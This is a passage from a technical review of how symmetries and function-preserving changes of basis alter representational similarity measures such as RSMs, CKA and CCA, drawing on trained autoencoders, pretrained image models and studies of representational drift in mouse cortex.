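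If the rotation only moves activations from one place to another, it acts as a permutation. Permutations are orthogonal, so the RSM doesn't change. On a pixel grid, this is exact only for some angles. *GC-LIF* (2026), which builds rotation symmetry into a spiking network, points out that rotations permute the pixels when the group consists of quarter or half turns. After a 45-degree turn, most pixels land between grid points, so the network has to interpolate.

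Designers use permutations because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Shuffling the neurons and then applying ReLU therefore gives the same result as applying ReLU and then shuffling. A rotation that mixes neurons doesn't have this property. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) shows that if every layer of a ReLU network is equivariant, the symmetry must act on the hidden layers by permutations, possibly combined with positive rescaling of individual neurons.

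The rescaling is a loophole. The matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}$$

swaps two neurons while doubling one activation and halving the other. Applying it twice changes nothing, so it is a legitimate way for a mirror flip to act on a layer. But $M$ is not orthogonal, and a layer on which the flip acts this way has a gauge-dependent RSM despite being equivariant. *Neural Fourier Transform* (2023) recalls a standard theorem that a change of basis can remove this kind of distortion for any compact group, a class that includes rotations and all finite groups. Standard equivariant designs avoid it from the start by using pure permutations.

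Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* that a network with ReLU or a similar activation function can be exactly equivariant to all rotations only if it is invariant to them. Intuitively, a tiny rotation would have to act as a permutation very close to the identity, and the only such permutation is the identity itself. Larger rotations are made up of tiny ones, so they must also act as the identity. Such a network has a gauge-independent RSM, but it can't output a direction.

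A symmetric output also doesn't guarantee symmetric hidden layers. Bökman and Kahl describe images in which an important feature always appears in several orientations at once. A network that detects the feature in just one orientation gives the right answer for every image and its mirror image, yet its hidden layer has no mirrored detectors. But when they penalised an image classifier for giving different outputs to an image and its mirror image, nearly every filter in its first layer either became symmetric or had a mirrored copy. Training on flipped images without the penalty produced less exact copies.

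### Why the four-neuron ring fails

The ring fails the condition because no matrix of any kind, orthogonal or not, describes what a 45-degree change of gauge does to its representations. At an offset of 0, the inputs at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have the representations

$$h(0^\circ)=(1,0,0,0),\quad h(45^\circ)=(0.71,0.71,0,0),\quad h(90^\circ)=(0,1,0,0).$$

The middle one is 0.71 times the sum of the other two. A matrix preserves such relations, so the same would have to hold after the change. At an offset of 45 degrees, however, the three representations are

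$$(0.71,0,0,0.71),\quad(1,0,0,0),\quad(0.71,0.71,0,0),$$

and 0.71 times the sum of the outer two is $(1,0.5,0,0.5)$.

The action is only piecewise linear, so each matrix applies only to the inputs that activate a given pair of neurons before the change and a given pair after it. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth count 16 such combinations of pairs over all inputs and offsets. Quarter turns are the exception, because one permutation of the neurons describes them for every input.

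Adding neurons to a ReLU ring never removes the gauge dependence completely. If the condition held for every rotation, the whole curve of representations would be the path of one point under a steadily turning orthogonal matrix, and such a path is smooth. The curve of a finite ReLU ring always has corners, so the condition must fail for some rotations. A layer of two neurons without ReLU, with activations $\cos\psi$ and $\sin\psi$, traces a smooth curve, and its RSM entry for two inputs is the cosine of the angle between them in every gauge.

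### When the gauge starts to matter

The equivalence proof fails at its first step if the inputs aren't symmetric. Handwritten digits, for example, are mostly upright. Turning the gauge by 180 degrees would give upright digits the activations that the network used to produce for upside-down ones, and the network may never have learned to tell upside-down digits apart.

In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) test whether a dataset is symmetric under rotation. They randomly rotate half of the examples and train a classifier to tell them from the rest. If the data are symmetric, the classifier can't beat 50% accuracy. On the MNIST digits with random quarter turns, it scored 86.9%. The maximum is 87.5%, because one in four of the rotated digits is turned by 0° and stays upright. On QM9, a dataset of small molecules, it scored 98.3% for rotations in three dimensions,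 but only 65.9% on small neighbourhoods of atoms from the same molecules. So a rotation can be fairly close to a symmetry of parts of the inputs even when it is far from a symmetry of the whole inputs.

A task can also break the symmetry. The digits 6 and 9 look alike after a half turn, so a classifier needs the image's orientation to tell them apart. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth say that a task fixes the gauge when the four cardinal orientations of a rotated image have special significance. If the four orientations are interchangeable, the task fixes the gauge only up to quarter turns. On the four-neuron ring, quarter turns are exactly the changes that leave the RSM unchanged, so any remaining difference between two matrices may matter to the task.

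Small changes to a task can change the answer. Telling horizontal from vertical winds breaks the full rotational symmetry, and this distinction lowered the CKA between the two rings. If the network instead has to report the wind's axis as the point $(\cos 2\psi,\sin 2\psi)$, the task is equivariant under every rotation. The best linear readouts of the two rings then have the same average squared error over the whole circle. Their errors would differ again if the loss counted only the first coordinate, because that loss isn't invariant.

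Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that the equivalence also holds with noise, as long as the noise process is fixed and depends on the input only through the noiseless activations $h(x)$. A gauge transformation then gives $gx$ the distribution of noisy responses that $x$ had, so the same proof applies. Additive noise meets this condition if its distribution is the same for every input and every gauge. The noise can be stronger in one neuron than in the others, because that neuron's noise stays the same when its receptive field moves.

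Poisson noise, a common model of how many spikes a neuron fires, also qualifies. If neuron $i$ fires on average $T h_i(x)$ spikes in a time window $T$, the variance of the count is also $T h_i(x)$, so the noise depends on the input only through the activation. The average counts are $T$ times the noiseless activations, so an RSM of averages has every entry multiplied by $T^2$ and depends on the gauge in the same way as before.

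The equivalence fails if the noise depends directly on where the input lies. Suppose turbulence from a nearby wall makes every neuron less reliable in northerly winds, whatever its activation. Then it matters which receptive fields face north, so two offsets can differ in average accuracy.

### What a finite set of probes can show

The theorem is about all pairs of inputs, but a researcher can test only some of them. If a single entry changes under a gauge transformation, no orthogonal matrix can describe that transformation. Finding no change in the tested entries doesn't prove that an orthogonal matrix can describe it.

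The four-neuron ring is a counterexample. Offsets of 22.5 and 67.5 degrees give identical RSMs on the four compass points, because $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$ is 0.35 for both. The RSMs differ once a fifth probe is added at 45 degrees, since its entry with the probe at 0 degrees is 0.85 for one offset and 0.71 for the other. At these offsets, the representations of the four compass points span the whole activation space, so they completely determine a candidate matrix $O$, but $O$ still gives the wrong representation for the input at 45 degrees.

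The proof above requires the dot products between each new input and the basis inputs, so a match among the basis inputs alone does not establish the result for any other input. Gupta and colleagues therefore limit the finite version of their theorem to the inputs in the sample.

A test on a finite set of probe inputs can be conclusive if we know enough about the encoder. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that the test is conclusive if every input's representation is a weighted sum of the probes' representations, with the same weights before and after the gauge transformation. A linear encoder meets this condition when the symmetry is also linear, as rotation is, and the probes span the input space. A ReLU layer generally doesn't, because the weights in the sum change when different neurons become active.

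## Does the effect appear in trained networks?

So far we have placed the receptive fields by hand. Training could avoid the gauge problem by ending at the same gauge every time, or by spreading many broad receptive fields so densely that the gauge hardly affects the RSM. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained several kinds of autoencoder and found that neither outcome is guaranteed.

### Noisy training keeps turning the ring

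The smallest network has two inputs, four ReLU neurons and two outputs, and is trained to reproduce its inputs. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction, so they vary in length as well as in angle. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Here each batch contains a single example, which makes the adjustments very noisy. Weight decay also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

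The four weight vectors settled at right angles to one another, as in the hand-built ring. The set then kept rotating until training ended, and the RSM changed with it. Networks that started from different random weights had different offsets after the same amount of training.

The offset drifts because the average error is the same at every offset. Weight decay keeps the reconstruction slightly imperfect, so each new example still moves the weights slightly out of their arrangement. Later examples move them back to an arrangement with low error, but its offset may differ from the old one, and these small shifts add up.

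Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, had already studied this kind of drift in a linear network, where the representations change over time but the RSM stays the same. In a network with ReLU, the RSM changes too.

### How fifteen neurons come to act like four

The large gauge effect seen in a four-neuron network can also occur in bigger networks. The effect shrinks quickly as a network grows if its broadly tuned neurons are spread evenly around the circle, but training doesn't always spread them that way. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained fifteen neurons with single-example batches and a somewhat higher learning rate, the weight vectors gradually lined up along four perpendicular directions. The four groups then kept rotating together, and the RSM again varied widely.

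Neurons that point the same way contribute to the RSM as if they were one. Suppose that the neurons in a group have the shared direction $w$ and amplitudes $a_j$. Their joint contribution to the entry for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\Bigl(\sum_j a_j^2\Bigr)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x'),$$

which is what a single neuron of amplitude $\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}$ would contribute. If the four groups are equally strong, the cosine has its full range of 0.5 again.

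This collapse depends on the noise. The fifteen weight vectors stayed spread out with a slightly lower learning rate and batches of 100 examples, which average out most of the noise.

An activity penalty can produce a sparse ring even with the larger batches. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth added an $L_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the hidden activations and represents the energy a brain uses for firing. Eleven of the fifteen neurons became inactive, and the other four formed a ring with a different offset in each of three runs.

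A ring of four neurons has the lowest activation penalty, as a short calculation shows. Suppose each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors are equal, which weight decay encourages. To reconstruct points on the unit circle exactly, $n$ evenly spaced neurons (with $n$ even) need weight vectors of length $2/\sqrt n$, and their activations then sum to $2\sqrt n/\pi$ on average. The total is 2.55 for sixteen neurons and 1.27 for four, the smallest number that can cover the circle. Aligning sixteen neurons in four equal groups would leave the total at 2.55, so silencing neurons can reduce the penalty but aligning them does not.

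### Why the penalty leaves the gauge free

The penalty does distinguish between inputs. In the four-neuron ring, the total activation for an input at angle $\psi$ is

$$\cos\delta+\sin\delta,\qquad \delta=(\psi-\varphi)\bmod 90^\circ .$$

The penalty is 1 for an input on a preferred direction and 1.41 for an input midway between two of them. Changing the offset $\varphi$ changes which inputs have a low penalty. If all directions are equally common, however, the average penalty is $4/\pi$, or 1.27, at every offset, so it can't determine the offset.

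With a finite set of input directions, the penalty can be lower at some offsets than at others. If the only inputs are the four compass points, the average total is $\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi$, which is lowest at $\varphi=0$, where every input sits on a preferred direction. Rotating that arrangement by a quarter turn changes neither the penalty nor the RSM. The differences between offsets shrink quickly as the inputs become denser. With 180 evenly spaced directions, the average changes by less than 0.02% as the offset varies.

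Penalizing the sum of squared activations would not help even with a finite set, because that sum is the same for every input at every offset in any ring whose number of neurons is a multiple of four.

### Inputs on higher-dimensional spheres

On a circle, the gauge is one angle. In $d$ dimensions, a rotation has $d(d-1)/2$ independent angles, one for each pair of axes, so there are three in ordinary space and 45 in ten dimensions. Mathematicians don't know the most even way to place an arbitrary number of points on a sphere, so Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth considered neurons that come in pairs with opposite weight vectors. Let the rows of a matrix $U$ be the weight vectors of one neuron from each pair. If each neuron's outgoing weights equal its incoming weights, the network reconstructs its inputs if and only if $U^\top U=I$, and each such $U$ is a choice of gauge.

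For the probes, take the $d$ axis directions followed by their opposites. The RSM then has the form

$$\mathrm{RSM}=\begin{pmatrix}I+R&R\\R&I+R\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_{ij}=\tfrac12\sum_k|U_{ki}|\,|U_{kj}|\quad(i\neq j),$$

with zeros on the diagonal of $R$. Since $R$ is symmetric, it has $d(d-1)/2$ independent entries, as many as there are rotation angles. Each lies between 0 and 0.5, and for $d=2$ the single entry is the ring's $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$.

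The structure can distinguish gauge drift from ordinary noise. Each value in $R$ appears in four places above the RSM's diagonal, so those four entries should move together as the gauge drifts, whereas independent noise would move them separately. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained six neurons on three-dimensional Gaussian inputs, and the twelve non-zero entries above the diagonal moved together in three groups of four, as predicted. With twenty neurons and ten-dimensional inputs, the entries formed 45 groups of four.

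### A thousand autoencoders and one rotated character

In all these experiments, the direction is easy to read from the input. For a less direct test, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth took one handwritten character from Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of characters from old Japanese texts, and rotated it in steps of 2 degrees to make 180 images. The network receives only the 784 pixel values, but rotation is still a symmetry of the data. They chose a character with little symmetry of its own because a shape like a zero looks much the same after certain rotations, which would interfere with the symmetry they wanted to study.

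They trained 1,000 autoencoders from different random weights, each with a hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons. Training included weight decay, a small $L_1$ penalty and a little noise on the weights, which they chose to produce localized receptive fields. The resulting fields were uneven but roughly tiled the range of angles. The number of active neurons varied from run to run, and the figures below come from the networks that ended with fifteen. Networks with other numbers behaved similarly.

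Nobody set the gauge in these networks, so it had to be inferred from the tuning curves. The activation of the most active neuron, plotted against rotation angle, has a bump at each preferred angle, fifteen in one full turn. A Fourier transform splits this curve into regular waves, and the strongest has fifteen cycles per turn. The position of its crests is the estimate of $\varphi$. The crests are 24 degrees apart, so the method can't distinguish offsets that differ by 24 degrees, but such offsets would give the same RSM if the neurons were identical.

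Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth first changed the gauge directly, by shifting all the tuning curves of a trained network by the same angle and recomputing the RSM for a range of shifts. The RSM entry for two images rose and fell once per receptive-field spacing, as in the ring.

They then compared the independently trained networks. The cosine between two images 25 degrees apart formed a U when plotted against the inferred gauge, and it correlated with the distance from gauge zero ($r=0.76$). This shape makes sense because 25 degrees is almost exactly the spacing between receptive fields, so both images sit at nearly the same position relative to their nearest receptive fields. As in the narrowly tuned ring, the cosine is lowest when the images fall on the preferred angles and highest when they fall midway between them. The reconstruction loss showed no such pattern ($r=0.03$, $p=0.56$).

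They also computed the CKA between the normalised RSMs for every pair of networks. The CKA fell steadily as the difference in gauge grew ($r=-0.91$). The correlation was weaker with raw RSMs ($r=-0.56$), probably because raw dot products also depend on how strongly each network responds.

The correlation of $-0.91$ means that CKA falls very regularly as the gauge difference grows, but it does not measure how far CKA falls. A fall from 1 to 0.99 could produce the same coefficient as a fall from 1 to 0.5. The correlation of 0.76 means that the inferred gauge accounts for about 58% of the variance in that entry ($0.76^2\approx0.58$). The rest could come from uneven receptive fields and errors in the inferred gauge.

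The p-value for the CKA result ($p<0.001$) also needs caution, because each network belongs to many pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent observations. A fairer test would shuffle the inferred gauges among the networks and recompute the correlation many times, though a coefficient this large would almost certainly remain significant.

The lack of a significant correlation with the loss doesn't show that no relationship exists. An $r$ of 0.03 with a p-value of 0.56 implies a sample of several hundred networks, which makes a correlation much above 0.15 unlikely. A correlation across networks also leaves open whether some other property varies with the gauge. Shifting the tuning curves of a single network rules this out because it changes only the gauge.

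### Pretrained vision models

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also tested three standard image models that other researchers had trained for general use: two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and a transformer, DINOv2-S/14. The models have about 12 to 29 million parameters. For each model, they computed the RSM from its final features for 360 rotated copies of the Kuzushiji character.

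They changed the gauge by shifting all the rows and columns of the RSM by the same number of places, which gives each image the representation of a rotated one. They then computed the CKA between the shifted and original RSMs. The shift would make no difference if rotating the image acted on the features as an orthogonal matrix. In all three models, CKA varied systematically with the shift.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call this only an existence proof that pretrained models can have gauge-dependent RSMs. It does not establish how common or how large the effect is, or whether it matters to the models' function. The last limitation is the most serious, because photographs, like handwritten digits, are mostly upright, and recognizing the objects in them probably doesn't respect exact rotation symmetry. The angle may therefore not be a gauge variable for these models' task. The experiment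 also compares each model with a relabelled copy of itself, so the Kuzushiji autoencoders remain the better evidence that separately trained networks can have different RSMs because of the gauge.

### Do wide networks escape?

The largest hidden layer that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained themselves had 32 neurons, while layers in practical networks often have thousands. They cite theoretical work suggesting that RSMs become stable as the number of neurons in each layer goes to infinity. In their own formula for broadly tuned rings, the effect also shrinks with the square of the number of neurons. But they give two reasons why a wide layer may still be vulnerable.

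The effect depends on the effective number of neurons, which can be smaller than the number in the layer. A layer of fifteen neurons that has collapsed onto four directions has the RSM of a four-neuron ring, and a penalty on activity can have the same result. Whether this happens in large networks is an open question, because the collapse occurred with single-example batches and disappeared with batches of 100. Large layers do sometimes represent a particular variable with only a few units, as with the ten features that track line position in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But an RSM adds up contributions from the whole layer, so the gauge of a small group will show clearly if the probe stimuli differ mainly in the variable that the group represents, and will be hard to see if other neurons account for most of the differences.

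The other reason is that they expect the number of neurons needed to grow exponentially with the dimension of the symmetric inputs. This argument is convincing for neurons that each respond to a small region of the input space. For example, eight positions along each of six independent circular variables make 262,144 combinations.

The argument is weaker for very broad receptive fields. In a layer of ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are independent Gaussian draws, each neuron responds to half of the sphere. Each RSM entry is then a sum over $n$ independent neurons, so its relative error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension of the inputs. Between two such layers of 1,000 neurons, the cosine for a pair of perpendicular inputs would typically differ by about 0.03, again regardless of dimension. This is only a rough guide because training moves the weights away from random draws, but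 it suggests that width reduces the effect as long as the neurons stay broadly tuned and don't align.

### Drift in brains

Neurons in many brain areas also change what they respond to over days and weeks, even while the animal performs a familiar task as well as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift, and the RSM is one of their main tools for testing whether anything stays constant despite the drift.

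Earlier theories predicted that the RSM would stay stable as representations drift. Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models*, simulated networks that learn to make the similarities between their outputs match the similarities between their inputs. They added random noise to every connection update. In a linear version, the representations rotated rigidly, so the RSM did not change. In a version with nonnegative outputs, trained on inputs from a ring, the receptive fields drifted around the ring but kept their spacing, and the RSM stayed nearly constant.

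That result is compatible with the drifting RSMs in the four-neuron autoencoder. If enough receptive fields overlap, the RSM is close to one that depends only on the angle between inputs, so the gauge has little effect on it. The learning objective itself does not keep the RSM fixed. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that when the input similarities respect the symmetry, the average mismatch between input and representational similarities is the same in every gauge, so individual entries of the RSM can change while the objective stays constant.

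Recordings from the cortex show that neurons' activity can change while the RSM stays stable. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, recorded more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked through a figure-8 maze in up to fourteen sessions over 47 days. The correlation between the population's activity at the same place in two sessions fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for the most distant ones. They computed an RSM for each session from the correlations between activity at 36 positions in the maze, and RSMs from different sessions had an average correlation of 0.957. A single orthogonal transformation per pair of sessions raised the correlation between the activity patterns from 0.33 to 0.98.

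Some of that stability would appear in any smooth code, because nearby positions produce similar activity. Every table therefore has a band of high values near its diagonal, and this alone makes the tables resemble one another. Peters and colleagues shuffled the positions as a control, but shuffling also destroys the band, so the control can't show how much of the 0.957 the band explains. A figure-8 maze also has no continuous symmetry, so one would not expect a drifting stimulus gauge there.

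Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for sounds in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*. They played 34 sounds to mice over two weeks. The tuning of single neurons in the auditory cortex changed progressively, but the table of similarities between sounds changed only slightly.

The main counterexample comes from smell. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) presented mice with four or eight dissimilar odours over 32 days. The difference between two days' correlation tables grew with the time between them ($\rho=0.4$, $p=0.023$) and approached the level for tables with shuffled odour labels. A linear classifier trained on the first day was close to chance by the last, but classifiers trained and tested on the same day lost little accuracy over the same period.

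A decoder's failure is weak evidence that a network's function has changed. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) let the weights of a linear network drift among values that all give the same function. A decoder trained on the network's initial representation quickly got worse, although the network's output had not changed.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth cite the olfactory data as a case in which unknown symmetries could matter, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found several changes at once in the mouse olfactory bulb, an earlier stage of the smell pathway. One was a rotation of the code, which would not change the RSM. The responses to some odours also moved closer together or further apart, depending on how similar they were, which does change the RSM. This may also change how well the animal can tell those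 odours apart, in which case it is not a gauge transformation.

Behaviour can also add to apparent drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) traces part of the drift in image responses to changes in how the viewer looks at the images. Peters and colleagues allowed for this kind of problem by removing the contribution of the mice's measured movements, and the drift slowed only slightly.

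*Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) reports that the RSM in mouse visual cortex changes slightly between sessions, by an amount that does not grow with the time between them. Either a drifting gauge or measurement noise around a fixed RSM could produce this pattern, since a drifting gauge would keep taking the RSM through the same limited set of matrices. A sharper test is to shift the rows and columns of the earlier matrix together and see whether some shift reproduces the later one. Researchers could do this with closely spaced orientations of a striped pattern, but not with eight unrelated odours, which have no natural order.

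## How do similarity measures react to a change of basis inside the network?

The other source of gauge freedom is a change of basis inside the network. It replaces a layer's activations $h$ with $Dh$ and the next layer's weights $W$ with $WD^{-1}$, where $D$ is an invertible matrix. Unlike the stimulus gauge, this change preserves the output for every input and requires no symmetry in the data.

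### A cosine that changes while the output does not

Suppose two neurons feed one output through the weights $W=(1,3)$, and three inputs have the representations $a=(1,1)$, $b=(1,-1)$ and $c=(0,1)$. The outputs are 4, −2 and 3. Multiplying the first neuron's activations by $k$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $k$ leaves its contribution to the output unchanged, because the two factors cancel. Here $D$ has $k$ and 1 on its diagonal, and the weights become $(1/k,\,3)$.

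| $k$ | Outputs for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Cosine of $a$ and $b$ | Cosine of $a$ and $c$ | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, −2, 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, −2, 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 4, −2, 3 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

At $k=1$, the nearest neighbour of $a$ is $c$. At $k=2$, it is $b$, whose output is furthest from that of $a$. At $k=10$, the representations of $a$ and $b$ are almost parallel, and CKA has fallen by half.

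For a general $D$, the dot product of two transformed vectors is

$$(Du)^\top(Dv)=u^\top G\,v,\qquad G=D^\top D .$$

If $D$ is orthogonal, $G$ is the identity matrix and nothing changes. Otherwise $D$ stretches some directions more than others, and its condition number $\kappa$ is the largest stretch divided by the smallest. Two perpendicular vectors can end up with any cosine between $-(\kappa^2-1)/(\kappa^2+1)$ and $+(\kappa^2-1)/(\kappa^2+1)$. The bound is 0.6 for $\kappa=2$ and 0.98 for $\kappa=10$, and the vectors $a$ and $b$ reach it.

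### Which changes of basis a network permits

The algebra assumes that some part of the network can produce $Dh$. A ReLU layer often can't. Its activations are never negative, for example, while those of $Dh$ may be. To keep the architecture the same, we have to change the weights in front of the ReLU, and the change must carry through it. That requires a pair of invertible matrices $A$ and $B$ with

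$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Az)=B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\quad\text{for every }z .$$

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which matrices satisfy this condition for several activation functions. For ReLU, as in equivariant layers, the only such matrices permute the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. Rescaling works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ when $c$ is positive. Mixing neurons fails because ReLU discards information needed to compute the mixture. For example, $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ both become $(1,0)$ after the ReLU, but before the ReLU their entries sum to 1 and 0, and no matrix applied afterward can recover that difference.

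A rotation of a ReLU layer is usually not a gauge transformation. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix, froze that layer and all earlier ones, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network recovered much more of its accuracy when the matrix was a permutation and rescaling than when it was a rotation.

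The invariance class of the RSM thus fits ReLU layers badly. The RSM stays the same under rotation, even though most rotations of a ReLU layer change the network's function, and it changes when single neurons are rescaled, which can be done without changing the function.

In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so all blocks must share one change of basis. Each block also normalizes the stream before using it, which restricts the change further. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) describes the two common cases. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotations and reflections don't change that number, so any of them is possible once the normalization's scaling factors are merged into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm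 also subtracts the average of the entries, so the rotation or reflection must leave the vector of all ones unchanged.

| Where the researcher reads the activations | Linear changes that preserve the function | Effect on the RSM |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Permutation and positive rescaling of neurons | Uneven rescaling changes it |
| Sigmoid layer | Permutation | None |
| Linear layer before a linear classifier | Any invertible matrix | Changes it unless the matrix is orthogonal |
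| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Any rotation or reflection | None |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that fix the all-ones vector | None |

So the RSM of a residual stream doesn't have this kind of gauge dependence if researchers compute it from the stream itself. If they compute it from the activations after normalization, it depends on whether the scaling factors are in the normalization step or the next weight matrix, even though the network computes the same function either way.

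### Same predictions, different neighbours

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much cosine similarities change in two small trained networks: a two-layer network for Digits (small images of handwritten numerals) and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Cain multiplied the hidden representations by an invertible matrix and the classifier's weights by its inverse. Every prediction stayed the same, and the output scores changed only by rounding error, about $10^{-5}$.

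The cosine between two inputs changed by 0.13 on average for Digits and by 0.05 for CIFAR-10. Cain also listed each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change of basis. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.72 in both networks. The similar overlap suggests that even small changes in cosine can reorder neighbours, probably because many candidates are almost equally close.

The overlap of 0.72 means that about 16% of the nearest neighbours changed, if the overlap is similar from one input to the next. Cain concludes that about 28% changed, which is too high because the overlap is a Jaccard index, the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. Two lists of ten that share eight have an index of $8/12$, or 0.67, and two that share nine have $9/11$, or 0.82, so an index of 0.72 corresponds to between one and two replacements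 in a list of ten.

A further experiment on CIFAR-10 varied the condition number $\kappa$ of the change-of-basis matrix. At $\kappa=1$ the matrix is orthogonal and the cosines did not change. The distortion grew with $\kappa$. At $\kappa=20$ the average cosine had changed by 0.08, and 37% of the images had a new closest neighbour. The cosine between perpendicular vectors can change by as much as 0.995 at $\kappa=20$, so a typical pair of images is far from the worst case.

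These experiments show that a network's function does not determine its cosines and neighbour lists. They don't measure how much two separately trained networks would differ for this reason, because Cain chose the matrices. If the hidden layer ends in a ReLU, applying a general matrix amounts to adding a linear layer, so the altered network has a slightly different architecture from the original.

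### CKA is not immune

Cain lists CKA and canonical correlation analysis as methods whose results "tend to remain more stable under invertible linear transformations". This is true of canonical correlation analysis, but CKA is invariant only to orthogonal maps and uniform scaling. Its drop from 1 to 0.49 in the two-neuron example shows that it is not stable under all invertible linear transformations.

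Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) first finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the probe stimuli. It then finds another pair, uncorrelated with the earlier sums, and repeats this until the smaller layer has no dimensions left. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. If $D$ is invertible, the activations $Dh$ and $h$ have the same set of weighted sums, so $D$ can't change the score.

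Kornblith and colleagues put the two measures side by side by splitting each layer's activity into principal components. These are uncorrelated patterns of variation, ordered by how much of the variance they carry. Write $u_i$ for the values of the $i$-th component over the probe stimuli, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ for its variance, with primes for the other network. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,(u_i^\top u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}},\qquad \mathrm{CCA}=\frac1p\sum_{i,j}(u_i^\top u'_j)^2 ,$$

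where $p$ is the number of neurons in the smaller layer and CCA is the version with squared correlations. CKA weights each match by the variance of the components involved, while CCA weights all components equally. Stretching a direction changes the variances, so CKA changes. It can't change the set of patterns that weighted sums of the neurons can produce, and CCA depends only on that set.

### Rescaled copies of ImageNet networks

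*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) tested CKA on changes of basis that ReLU networks permit, using three pretrained image classifiers (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet). Armenta multiplied each hidden neuron's activation by its own random factor between 0 and 2, then adjusted the other weights so that the network still computed exactly the same function. Armenta made fifty such copies of each network, each with new random factors.

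Armenta then used debiased CKA to compare each network's features just before the classifier with those of its copies, on 25,000 ImageNet images. Debiased CKA removes the upward bias that ordinary CKA has when the number of inputs is limited. For reference, Armenta also computed the score between the three original networks.

| Networks compared | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| ResNet-152 and its rescaled copies | 0.91 |
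| DenseNet-121 and its rescaled copies | 0.90 |
| GoogLeNet and its rescaled copies | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet | 0.54 |
| ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet | 0.36 |

Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore have a debiased CKA of 0.90. But the copies still score far higher than any pair of different architectures. Rescaling in this range lowers the score by 0.06 to 0.10, so it is unlikely to explain scores of 0.36 to 0.54 by itself.

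The other measures of the features also fell short of a perfect match. RSA, for instance, gave 0.84 for ResNet-152 and 0.96 for GoogLeNet. CCA was not tested, but it would have scored exactly 1 because rescaling is an invertible map.

The solver for one measure, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, failed, and Armenta discarded its results. This measure compares two sets of points by matching them so as to preserve the distances within each set, and a value of 0 normally means a perfect match. The solver returned 0 for every network and its copies, but this doesn't show that the measure recognized the copies, because the solver also failed on pairs of different architectures. The cause was probably a solver setting that didn't suit the size of the distances, though Armenta did not confirm this.

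### How much depends on the range

Armenta stresses that every figure depends on the range of the random factors. A simplified case gives a sense of how strongly. Suppose that a wide layer's neurons are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that we multiply each by an independent random factor $\tau$. The CKA between the layer and its copy is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau^2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\tau^4]}} .$$

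This gives 0.75 for factors spread evenly between 0 and 2, 0.88 for factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0.99 for factors between 0.9 and 1.1. A wide enough spread would bring the value close to 0.

The real networks score higher than 0.75, most likely because their neurons are correlated. If all neurons rose and fell together, the layer would have only one principal component. Rescaling would then leave CKA at 1, since there would be no other component whose relative variance could change.

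The important question is how widely such factors vary between networks that researchers actually train. Weight decay, the standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, limits the variation. Suppose that a ReLU neuron's incoming weights have length $p$ and its outgoing weights length $q$. Rescaling the neuron by $c$ makes the penalty on these weights proportional to

$$c^2p^2+\frac{q^2}{c^2},$$

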